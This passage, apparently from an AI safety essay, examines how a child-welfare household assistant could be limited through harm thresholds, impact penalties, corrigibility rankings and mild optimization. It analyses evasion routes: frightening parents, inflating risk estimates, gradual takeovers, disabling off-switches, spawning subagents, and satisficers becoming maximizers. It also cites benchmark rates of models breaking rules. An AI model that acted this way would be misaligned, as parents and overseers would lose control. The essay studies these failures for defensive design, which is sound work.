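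In the household diagram, the cap adds a node for the capped score after *W* but removes no arrows. A path still runs from the assistant's decision through the parents' beliefs to the score, so by the criterion of Everitt and colleagues, the diagram still allows an incentive to influence those beliefs. Whether the incentive exists depends on the numbers. If the child will be well above 40 with or without swimming lessons, the capped agent gains nothing by arguing for them. But suppose the takeover needs the parents' agreement, and frightening them raises the chance of agreement from 20% to 60%. The capped agent then frightens them because it expects to gain 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points by doing so.

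### A rule or a price

With the gate, by contrast, no gain in welfare allows the assistant to override the parents while the estimated risk is 10% or less. The assistant looks for the action with the highest expected welfare among those it may take.

This holds only if designers build the gate as a real prohibition. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, describe the difference for AI agents in general. Their ideal agent maximizes its usefulness among the actions that keep within a safety limit. The agent they warn about instead maximizes

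U(*a*) − λ × (1 if *a* breaks the limit, otherwise 0),

where U(*a*) is the usefulness of action *a* and λ is a fixed penalty. Such an agent breaks the limit whenever doing so gains more than λ.

In the household, a penalty of 3 points for a forbidden override would prevent the takeover, which gains 0.5, but not the music lessons, which gain 4.9. Since W runs from 0 to 100, only a penalty of more than 100 points is sure to prevent every forbidden override. With a smaller penalty, the assistant would still override the parents whenever doing so raised W by more than the penalty.

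Crossing the serious-harm threshold permits intervention but does not require it. Mill's harm principle works the same way. The political philosopher Ben Saunders (2020), in *A sufficiency threshold is not a harm principle*, points out that for Mill, preventing harm to others is the only good reason for coercion, but not always a sufficient one. Similarly, a court that finds a serious risk may still decide to leave a family alone. But once the threshold is crossed, a welfare-maximizing assistant overrides the parents whenever that raises the child's expected welfare, even by a hundredth of a point.

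The rule also has to limit what the assistant may do once the gate is open. If an empty inhaler raises the risk to 15%, a gate that simply allows the assistant to override the parents would let it order the refill and also enroll the child in music lessons. Diekema's least-intrusion condition rules this out in medicine. The designers would have to restrict each permission to dealing with the danger that opened the gate, and end it when that danger passes. After a long takeover, though, it may be hard to tell whether the danger has passed, because the parents have had no chance to show how they would manage now.

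### What the assistant can do while the gate is closed

A gate on overriding leaves the assistant free to watch the family and argue with the parents. It could spend months trying to persuade them to hand over all decisions about the child. If they agree, the takeover isn't an override, so the gate doesn't apply. If the attempt has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 0.3 points of expected welfare to a maximizer, minus whatever the family loses during it.

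Writers on the harm threshold disagree about whether it should cover this sort of influence. Saunders notes that Mill's principle restricts only coercion and permits advice and encouragement. Maggie Taylor (2023), in *The harm threshold and Mill's harm principle*, uses "interference" more broadly, to include educating, counseling and supporting parents. A threshold with Taylor's scope would stop the campaign, but it would also stop the assistant from reminding the parents about an inhaler while the risk was still 8%, when a reminder is most useful. Designers would do better to forbid particular methods, such as hiding messages, at every level of risk than to forbid all advice below the threshold.

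In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), experts already wanted separate thresholds for separate acts. They wanted an AI companion to involve parents only in crises, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm, and to offer the young person resources or nudges in less severe cases. Parents and experts agreed that an alert should give context and guidance, not a raw transcript. The threshold for involving parents protects the child's privacy by limiting what the AI tells them, whereas a threshold for overriding parents protects their authority.

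The assistant also has to keep monitoring while the gate is closed, and the gate gives a welfare maximizer another reason to read more, since a worrying message could bring permission to act. Suppose the assistant starts with an honest estimate of 2% for every household it serves and then keeps reading. Its updated estimates must still average 2%, so they can exceed 10% in fewer than one household in five. That limit still allows the gate to open for a large share of families, whereas it would open for none if the assistant stopped at its first estimate. The danger in those homes really is higher, so an override may be justified, but the assistant has to read everyone's messages to find them.

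### Who estimates the risk

Honest mistakes in estimating risk are a problem for any trigger. With a gate in front of a welfare maximizer, the assistant also gains by overestimating the risk. If it supplies its own estimate, it can open the gate to a takeover worth half a point by reporting 11% instead of 2%.

The assistant would have less reason to increase the actual risk than to inflate its estimate. Letting the risk rise from 2% to 11%, perhaps by not mentioning the empty inhaler, would lower expected welfare by 0.09 × 50 = 4.5 points, nine times what the takeover would add. Inflating the estimate would not lower the child's welfare, at least as W measures it.

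An assistant can inflate its estimate of a risk without saying anything false. If the risk of serious harm is 2% a year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such harm before the nine-year-old turns 18 is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Both numbers are correct, but only the second passes the 10% threshold. Designers therefore have to fix in advance both the period and what counts as one danger. Otherwise an assistant could add up the chances of a dozen unrelated accidents until they pass 10%.

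The parents could make the estimate instead, or at least correct it. Parents who spoke to Mei and colleagues about an assistant for teaching children about emotions worried that they might disagree with its assessments, and the researchers recommend letting parents question or adjust them. *Position* (2026), which proposes an optional chatbot mode that serves users' long-term well-being, would also let the user override the model. That works when the model's decisions concern the user's own life. But in a family, the user may be the parent who is hurting the child, and a parent who can set the estimate to zero can prevent the serious-harm rule from ever triggering.

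A separate program or a human reviewer could make the estimate instead. This would be an improvement, because neither would gain from a high estimate. But if the assistant chooses the evidence they see, a path runs from its decision through their estimate to the child's welfare. By the same criterion that applied to the parents' beliefs, the diagram then allows an incentive to influence the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore get the evidence directly and hear from the parents as well. An assistant acting for the child would have little reason to object, since more complete evidence also makes it easier to identify a child who is in danger.

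### A fixed level or a comparison

The 10% gate depends only on the risk under the parents' decision. Diekema's comparative test is whether that risk is significantly higher than under other options. The two tests give different results in some fairly ordinary cases. In the table, the comparative gate opens if the override would cut the risk by at least five percentage points.

| Case | Risk under the parents' decision | Risk after an override | Fixed gate at 10% | Comparative gate |
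|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small risks of everyday life | 2% | 1% | Closed | Closed |
| Empty inhaler | 15% | 2% | Open | Open |
| Inherited illness that the parents treat well | 30% | 30% | Open | Closed |
| Unfenced pond beside the house | 8% | 1% | Closed | Open |

The fixed gate handles the inherited illness badly because it lets the assistant overrule devoted parents even though doing so won't make the child any safer. The comparative gate handles the illness and the pond better, but its result depends on which alternatives the assistant considers and how the reduction in risk is measured. The takeover reduces the risk by only one percentage point, but that cuts it in half, so a comparative test based on ratios might let the assistant take over. Diekema's word "significantly" could refer to either measure.

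If both tests had to pass, the assistant would not overrule the sick child's parents. The pond would then stay unfenced unless the assistant could persuade the parents to fence it, but that drawback seems tolerable when persuasion is likely to work.

### Saunders on good-enough parenting

Saunders agrees with Diekema that parents' failure to do what is best for a child doesn't justify intervention, but he doubts that harm is the right threshold. He gives the example of parents who move to another town for work. Their child loses friends, changes schools, and ends up worse off than before and worse off than if the family had stayed. On either comparison the move harms the child, perhaps significantly, but nobody should stop it if the child still has a good life overall.

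Saunders also thinks intervention might be justified when parents have not harmed their child. Parents may have a duty to benefit their children, and they could fail in it badly enough to justify intervention even if the child is no worse off. One could reply that such a failure is a kind of harm, or define harm as whatever justifies intervention. Saunders answers that such a definition is circular, because harm could not then explain why the intervention was justified. He proposes asking instead whether the parents' decision is good enough.

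By his account, the stipulated line at W = 40 is closer to a standard of good-enough welfare than to a measure of harm. If the move lowers W from 80 to 60, the child loses 20 points but stays well above the line, so the assistant does not oppose the move. If the trigger were a large loss instead, the assistant would try to keep the family in town.

Saunders leaves open whether "good enough" should mean the same for every child or depend on the best available option, but an assistant's designers have to decide. For a child with a severe disability or in a very poor family, the highest achievable W might be 38. A fixed line would classify every choice those parents make as inadequate, and only a comparison with the available options would show that they are doing as well as anyone could.

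### Taylor on parental duty

Taylor, who works in healthcare ethics, argues that severity is the wrong test. On her reading of Mill, harming someone else brings a person's conduct under society's authority, but society is justified in intervening only if the harm comes from failing in a duty to the person harmed. She thinks supporters of the harm threshold conflate this authority with a justification for using it. Parents have many duties to their children beyond protecting them from serious harm, so she concludes that minor harms can justify intervention too. For example, she thinks the state may forbid smacking, even though a single smack hardly puts a child at risk of serious harm in Diekema's sense.

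A gate based on parental duty would open in different cases. Suppose the parents skip the child's dental checkups for years, which lowers W from 70 to 65 with almost no risk that it falls below 40. Taylor holds that children have a claim to adequate preventive care, so the parents' failure could justify an override. The gate would stay closed for the inherited illness, however high the risk, because parents who treat it properly have not failed in any duty.

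The second result is a strength of Taylor's view, since it avoids blaming parents for bad luck. The first is more worrying in software. A welfare maximizer would gain by describing as many choices as possible as breaches of duty, and Taylor's account gives it many duties to cite. She adds that a breach permits the state to intervene but doesn't require it to, and that prudence or other people's interests may weigh against intervening. An assistant's rules would need to include those reasons and a list of enforceable duties written by someone other than the assistant. Taylor is also discussing what a state may do about medical decisions, and a state's right to enforce a duty doesn't automatically extend to a family's AI assistant.

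### Harm compared with what?

All three designs depend only on how likely each outcome is. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that this misses an important part of what people mean by harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, but doctors favor the first, which kills no one who would have lived untreated.

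Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action by comparing each person's outcome with the outcome the same person would have had under a default action. For the assistant, with leaving the family alone as the default, the expected harm is

E[h | *a*] = E[max(0, W_default − W_*a*)].

The expected benefit E[b | *a*] is defined like the expected harm, but with the two terms reversed. The paper proves that the change in expected welfare equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

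The takeover that cuts the risk from 2% to 1% could work in two ways. In 100 similar households, it might save one of the two children who would have come to serious harm, without endangering anyone else. Or it might save both but ruin the life of a third child who would have been fine, perhaps by cutting that child off from every friend. Both versions have an expected welfare of 69.5, a capped score of 39.8 and a 1% probability of serious harm. But the expected harm caused by the takeover is zero in the first and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points in the second.

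An assistant could multiply this harm by a weight λ, which Richens and colleagues call harm aversion, and subtract the result from the score it maximizes. With λ = 2, the version that endangers a third child scores 69.5 − 1.0 = 68.5, which is worse than leaving the family alone at 69.0. The protective takeover still scores 69.5 at any λ because it harms no child. Harm aversion makes the assistant more careful with the child but gives the parents' authority no separate protection.

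A harm-averse assistant does avoid one fault of the harm minimizer, which treats every danger in a child's life as its own to remove. The harm-averse assistant gives extra weight only to the harm it would cause. Richens and colleagues describe a similar fault in an example where an assistant manages an investment for a woman named Alice. One option is a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalizes variation in her return never prefers this trade, and may cancel her investment instead, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return.

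They also prove that, under broad conditions, any goal that depends only on actions and outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions after some possible change in how actions lead to outcomes. Expected welfare, the capped score and the probability of serious harm are all goals of this kind. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a change is. Avoiding the problem requires a causal model of what would have happened to the same child if the assistant had acted differently. Nobody can observe that directly, and such a model would be very hard to build for a family.

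Whether an act counts as harm also depends on the default it is compared with. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob golf clubs. She has merely failed to benefit him, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them. Parents who don't pay for music lessons have likewise done no harm if the default is a childhood without lessons, but they have caused an expected harm of 4.9 points if the default includes lessons. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. An assistant that could make that choice could count every missed improvement as a harm.

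*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. In its definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than the outcome of some alternative. This combines the fixed and comparative tests. With the default at 40, moving to another town doesn't count as harm, because the child's welfare stays above 40. An inherited illness doesn't count as harm by the parents, because they didn't cause it. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default. They also allow that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of what is good for the child may be the one to use.

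Richens and colleagues object that people can suffer harm without ending up badly off, as when someone steals half of a lottery winner's prize. This objection matters more for judging the assistant than for judging the parents. If the assistant overrode the parents and lowered a child's welfare from 90 to 60, the change would not count as harm under a default of 40. Designers could use a fixed level to judge when parents have gone too far and the counterfactual measure to judge the assistant, which would then be held responsible for harm whenever it left a child worse off than the parents would have.

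### Missing experiments

No published experiment seems to have compared a household assistant told to maximize a child's welfare with one told to act only on serious harm. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on families and language models, found little evidence even on related questions: what happens when a family's values conflict with professional obligations or a platform's rules, and how families settle disagreements over what parents may see.

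The nearest evidence comes from other settings. Wang and colleagues put ten models through simulated dilemmas in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, where half of the available actions broke an ethical or safety rule. Most models chose violations in more than 65% of cases, and Gemini-3-Flash did so in more than 98%. In one healthcare dilemma, the forbidden option was to blame a misdiagnosis on the patient's medical history. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers had another model revise each dilemma until the conflict was severe, and the models are old by late 2026. They do suggest that an assistant may weigh a gate written only into its instructions against its other goals and sometimes override it. A gate in the software that controls the tablet or the bank account would be safer, because the assistant couldn't reason its way around it.

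Instructions can still change behavior. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) tested an agent built on the small Llama 2 7B model in text adventure games. Telling the agent to behave well reduced its ethical violations while its score stayed about the same. But the games awarded fixed points for success, and the agent did not have to weigh a child's safety against a parent's wishes. A direct test could give assistants the same simulated family and vary only the instruction. The most informative case would be a small risk of serious harm that the assistant could halve by taking over, since an assistant that treats "prevent serious harm" as a goal would take over and one that treats it as a gate would not.

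## Comparison with impact measures

A permission gate depends on an estimate of how much danger the child is in. AI safety researchers have also studied impact measures, which limit an agent without needing that estimate. An impact measure penalizes an agent according to how much it changes the world, or its own power over the world, compared with a baseline such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

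### A penalty on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the idea a simple general form. Their AI maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its success at its task, R is the size of its impact and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The task score has an upper limit and the penalty has none, so the AI can't make up for an enormous impact with an enormous success. The baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on.

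R is hard to define because every act moves atoms that move other atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R then measures how much turning on the AI changes the probabilities of the values these features could take. An AI that seized power would disturb many of them at once. Because R is based on probabilities, it does not count effects that the AI could not have foreseen. If the AI serves apricots to a capricious voter who then swings a very close election, its impact still counts as low.

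The weight μ is a problem too. Designers could start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that one small reduction might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behavior. A working penalty also blocks some things that people badly want. A low-impact AI would not aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, because deflecting it would change the world a great deal. (Their workaround uses two AIs that each compute one coordinate, on the assumption that the other AI is off.)

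### Lost options and changed abilities

Later measures look at what the agent is still able to bring about. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract from the agent's reward a multiple of

d = (1/|S|) × Σ over *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0).

Here S is the set of all possible states of the world, and R(*x*; *s*) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, penalizes both equally.

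Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of test goals besides its real task and checks how much each action changes its ability to achieve them. Let Q_i(*s*, *a*) be the score the agent could expect on test goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent maximizes

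R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(*s*, ∅),

where R is the ordinary reward and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing by the total turns the change into a fraction of the agent's present ability. Because of the absolute value, gains in ability cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes more able than it would have been, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

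### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, which are small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In each, the agent could earn a reward and could cause one specific side effect.

| Test | Side effect | Agent with no penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushes a crate into a corner for good | Causes it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
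| Damage | Bumps into a pacing human | Causes it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Correction | Disables its own off-switch | Causes it | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Offset | Rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back | Avoids it | Causes it | Avoids it |
| Interference | Stops a pallet from reaching a human | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

Nobody told the agents what counted as a side effect. The test goals were random, and as few as five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between goals, since a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many of them.

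The details of the impact penalty mattered more than its general idea. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses of ability, their agent disabled the off-switch. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains.

Most of these agents had a perfect model of what each move would do, which no household assistant has. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, mention follow-up work that extended attainable utility preservation to more complex environments.

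### What the household passwords cost

Suppose a parent offers to save the household passwords in the assistant's account. The designers have picked three test goals: restocking the pantry, filling the family's Saturdays and keeping the house warm. The assistant's ability to achieve them is scored at 10, 8 and 6 if it does nothing, and 13, 11 and 6 if it holds the passwords. The total change is 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, and dividing by the original total of 24 gives 0.25. Multiplying by a penalty weight of 4 gives a penalty of 1.0 point for holding the passwords.

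If the passwords would raise the child's welfare by 0.5 points, the assistant turns them down. But suppose the child is wheezing, neither parent answers, and the assistant needs a password to unlock the front door for paramedics. Having the password might then be worth 30 points, far more than the penalty.

Under an impact penalty with weight λ, the assistant acts whenever the gain in welfare is greater than λ times the change in its abilities. The welfare gain needed to justify an act is therefore higher for more intrusive acts, to the extent that the change in the assistant's own power reflects intrusiveness.

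| Action | Change in abilities | Welfare gain needed at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the parents about the inhaler | 0 | Any gain |
| Order one refill | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hold the household passwords | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Take over what the child eats and where the child goes | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Like a fixed penalty of 3 points for each forbidden override, the impact penalty prevents the takeover that halves a 2% risk but not the music lessons. The lessons barely affect what the assistant can do, so if the change is 0.02, their penalty is only 0.08 points. Since the lessons gain 4.9 points, designers would need a weight above 245 to prevent them. At that weight, the penalty for using the passwords would exceed 61 points, and the assistant would not use them even to let in the paramedics. No single weight prevents the lessons and allows the rescue, but the permission gate does both.

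These penalties also depend on the parent's offer being the assistant's only chance to get the passwords. In the formula, Q_i(*s*, ∅) measures what an agent can achieve if it does nothing for one step and then does its best. If the passwords are in a shared note that the assistant can open any day, it can achieve almost as much by waiting until tomorrow as by taking them now, so the penalty nearly disappears. One version of Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its off-switch for this reason, since it could also have done so a step later. The version that passed compared what the agent could achieve after several further steps of inaction.

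### The child's danger and the assistant's effects

A serious-harm trigger depends on the child's condition, while an impact measure depends on the agent's effects. They give different results when the child is safe and the intervention is small, or when the child is in danger and the intervention is large.

| | Small change in the assistant's abilities | Large change in the assistant's abilities |
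|---|---|---|
| **Child safe** | Imposing music lessons: the gate forbids it, the penalty allows it | Taking over to halve a 2% risk: both prevent it |
| **Child in danger** | Ordering an inhaler refill: both allow it | Taking over the household because the inhaler is empty: the gate allows it, the penalty prevents it unless the gain is large |

An impact measure never requires a rescue, because it can only subtract points, and Turner and colleagues' version gives no penalty for doing nothing. With a weight of 150, the penalty for the passwords is 37.5 points, so the assistant leaves the paramedics outside. A trigger doesn't require a rescue either, but once its condition is met, a welfare maximizer will attempt any rescue that it expects to help.

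A bare trigger, however, doesn't limit the size of the response. Suppose the parents in the empty inhaler case are slow to answer messages, so a reminder would reduce the 15% risk only to 6%. W is again 70 if nothing goes wrong and 20 if something does.

| Action | Risk of serious harm | Expected W | Expected W minus penalty at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 15% | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Remind the parents | 6% | 67.0 | 67.0 |
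| Order the refill | 2% | 69.0 | 68.96 |
| Order the refill and take over | 1% | 69.5 | 65.5 |

The risk is above 10%, so the serious-harm trigger allows the assistant to act. A welfare maximizer then takes over the household to gain the last half point. With an impact penalty, it only orders the refill.

### How necessity and least intrusion limit the response

Two of Diekema's eight conditions set the same limit. The necessity condition requires that the response be needed to prevent the danger, and the least-intrusion condition rules out the takeover because the refill is less intrusive and works about as well.

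Of the eight conditions, least intrusion most resembles an impact measure, because both favor the smaller of two interventions. But Diekema's condition compares only interventions that would prevent the harm, whereas an impact penalty can lead the assistant to accept more risk to the child in exchange for a smaller intervention. If the weight is 300, ordering the refill scores 69 − 3 = 66, less than the reminder's 67, so the assistant chooses the reminder and leaves the child at a 6% risk.

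Designers could use an impact measure to put the condition into practice. Once the gate opened, the assistant would consider only the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest achievable, and choose the one with the smallest impact. Here the lowest risk is 1%, so the refill and the takeover both qualify, and the assistant would order the refill. (While there was still time, the imminence condition would have it try the reminder first.) Designers would have to set a tolerance, but not an exchange rate between welfare and intrusion. If they set the tolerance at half a percentage point instead of one, the assistant would take over.

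### Baselines in a changing family

Both the penalty and the combined rule need a baseline, and in a household each of the standard choices goes wrong somewhere.

The simplest baseline for an impact measure is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square, but relative reachability and attainable utility penalties with this baseline led it to take the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. Families change constantly, often irreversibly. If the baseline were the family's state on the day the parents installed the assistant, the assistant would have a reason to resist a new school, a new sibling or the child giving up a bedtime story.

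Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes this problem, since the child would have grown up anyway. But it can give the agent a reason to undo its own help. In the vase test, the agent earned its reward by taking the vase off the belt, then put it back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. A household assistant scored on the child's welfare throughout would lower its score by doing something similar. But if its designers gave it a one-time reward for ending an emergency, it could order the refill, collect the reward, and then cancel the next refill to reduce its remaining penalty.

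Some undoing is good, however. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. They distinguish the steps an agent takes toward its goal, which it should reverse, from the results people wanted, which it should leave in place, and they conclude that no existing baseline reliably separates the two. In the household, the assistant should return the passwords after the emergency but leave the inhaler full.

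Turner and colleagues' formula compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that moment, so an agent never gains by undoing its help or giving back control. When the assistant has the passwords, its abilities total 30, and returning them would change that total by 6. The penalty for returning them is 4 × 6/30 = 0.8 points, while keeping them carries no penalty. The formula works better when a parent changes the passwords, because blocking that change would leave the assistant more able than doing nothing would, and so carries a penalty of 1.0 points.

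This baseline also treats a parent's past loss of control as neutral. Once a mother has stopped managing the calendar, her not managing it becomes part of the baseline. A gradual takeover also incurs a smaller total penalty. The assistant loses 4.0 points if it doubles its abilities in one move, but 2.9 if it does so in ten equal steps of about 7.2%, at 0.29 per step. A half-point improvement to bedtime or groceries would more than offset the penalty for one such step.

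Doing nothing may not even be safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that does nothing crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Similarly, if an assistant has managed a child's medication for a year and then does nothing, the child misses a dose. Almost anything the assistant does to the family might look harmless compared with this baseline, so the baseline protects them less as they come to depend on the assistant more.

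### Counting the parents' options

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what the agent itself can do. If the assistant locks the father out of the thermostat, its own abilities may stay at 10, 8 and 6, in which case the penalty is zero. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a related loophole. An agent penalized for gains in its own ability can create a second agent, outside its control, and let that one gain the power. For example, a household assistant could set up a separate shopping program that holds the passwords.

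Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead count effects on other people. When their agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus

α × Σ P(V) × V(*s*),

apart from a discount for time. Each V is one possible account of how well others could do from the final state *s*, P(V) is its probability, and α is a "caring coefficient". A related version rewards the agent for leaving the world in a state where other people can still use their skills. In a family, that could mean that the father can still set the thermostat and the mother can still cancel a class.

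In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to build a box. If the first agent gives no weight to the other's interests, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. With a small caring coefficient, it returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's to −33. An assistant might prevent the parents' loss of a password just as easily if its objective counted that loss.

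Too much concern for one person can harm another. In a second example, someone's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that cares a little about the owner walks around the garden. One that cares ten times as much gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. A welfare maximizer is an extreme case because it gives no weight to anyone but the child.

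Counting other people's welfare also helps to distinguish good effects from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it may release a small amount of poison rather than a large amount of oxygen. A measure that counted only how much the parents changed could have the same flaw, because it would penalize the assistant for teaching a father to recognize an asthma attack. Alamdari and colleagues' measure would count what the father learned as a benefit, but it also gives the assistant a reason to improve the parents' lives whether or not they ask. Another of their formulas avoids this by giving no credit for leaving people better off than they were at the start.

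The method requires information about what other people value, and Alamdari and colleagues don't say how an agent would get it. Their main version also assumes that other people act only after the agent has finished. They suggest that a household robot working while the residents are out comes close to this, but a family assistant is never finished. People's scores may also be on different scales, which makes the weight on the parents' control even harder to choose.

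### Impact limits in 2025 and 2026

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty's weight automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after safe ones.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks the safety goals above the task. The agent has five goals, in order of priority:

1. Defer to the human.
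2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have little impact, by a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that can't see everything.
5. Do the task.

Each goal other than the task has enough weight that success at the task can't make up for violating it. In the password example, a weight above 400 would do this, because the change of 0.25 would then lower the agent's score by more than the entire 100-point welfare scale. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, where the agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact. For longer interactions, Nayebi bounds the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned its goals slightly wrong.

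An assistant built this way would not take over a household for half a point of welfare or impose music lessons, because it ranks deference above welfare gains. It also wouldn't unlock the door for paramedics without approval. Nayebi's game assumes that the human replies, but two sleeping parents may not. To permit a rescue, designers would have to rank an exception for serious harm above deference, and the theorems don't cover such an exception. The proof that the human benefits overall also assumes that the human stops the agent whenever stopping is better, but a parent who is hurting the child may not do so.

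Nayebi names several unsolved problems, including how to measure honesty and impact for agents that work for hours with many tools. Some tests of current agents check whether the agent had permission instead of measuring its impact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. An agent could finish a task and still do something unauthorized, such as contacting the wrong person. Such violations occurred in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% in the other tasks. Among models that completed similar numbers of tasks, violation rates differed by a factor of 4.7.

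"Do whatever is best for the child" is a very ambiguous request, so these results suggest that a household assistant would often go beyond what the parents meant. But the benchmark, like the privacy tests, needs tasks with clear limits, and this instruction sets none.

These tests also barely measure monitoring. Zhang notes that recent side-effect tests of tool-using agents focus on actions that change something, and treat reading as a wasted step at worst. An assistant could therefore pass such tests even if it read every message in the house.

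## Comparison with mild optimization

An impact penalty lowers the scores of intrusive actions, but the assistant still searches for the action with the highest score after the penalty. Mild optimization limits the search itself. The term covers any method that makes an agent pursue its goal less intensely than a full maximizer would.

Whether a weaker search helps depends on the errors in the assistant's estimates. Suppose its estimate of *W* is within half a point of the truth for every available action. The action it ranks highest can then be at most one point worse than the best one, since it can overrate its choice by at most half a point and underrate the best action by at most half a point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves the general result that if errors are at most ε, a maximizer's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best action. It also warns that errors that look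 small on tested cases may be much larger for the plans a hard search finds, and that the bound does not ensure safety if the score omits a critical constraint. *W* omits the parents' authority, so a household assistant could estimate *W* perfectly and still choose badly.

### Satisficers and what "good enough" lets through

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* in the 1950s for the way people stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. A satisficer is an agent that similarly accepts any action that meets a set standard, such as an expected welfare of 69.

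In the household with a 2% risk of serious harm, leaving the family alone has an expected *W* of 69.0, a takeover 69.5 and unwanted music lessons 73.9. All three meet a standard of 69, so a satisficing assistant could pick any of them. If the designers raise the standard to 69.2, leaving the family alone no longer qualifies but the takeover does. People who settle for good enough usually take the first ordinary option that comes to mind. A program may generate its options in a different order, and then an extreme plan is as acceptable as a modest one.

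A standard for average welfare can also let through terrible gambles. A plan with a 70% chance of a *W* of 90 and a 30% chance of the child's death, which counts as 0, averages 63 and so passes a standard of 60. (An agent with a capped objective would reject this plan, because the high outcomes earn it nothing extra.)

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, adds that a satisficer may accept turning itself into a maximizer. By definition, a maximizer expects to do at least as well by the goal as a satisficer in the same position. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that meets its standard, becoming a maximizer and leaving the plan to its new self also meets the standard. For a program that can rewrite itself, this may be the easier option.

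A reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its standard only by becoming a maximizer. A game-show contestant wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then raises the offer to 10 if she turns that down. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

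Other readers objected that if a satisficer planned the whole game in advance, it would refuse the 9. It would then avoid rewriting itself, but only because it already acts as a maximizer would. They also pointed out that an agent whose standard is already met has no need to change. Armstrong replied that the change would still be acceptable to it. His argument shows that satisficing does not rule out maximization, which is weaker than the title's claim about what satisficers want. This is still a concern for designers, because a household assistant with a standard of 69.2 could meet it by handing the child's schedule to a second program told to maximize *W*, and that program would impose the music lessons.

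### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact way to hold back. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her design, the quantilizer, which works in four steps:

1. Start from a trusted base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action under behavior the designers trust, such as that of careful human helpers.
2. Rank the actions by expected welfare.
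3. Keep the best ones until their combined probability under γ reaches a chosen fraction *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under γ.

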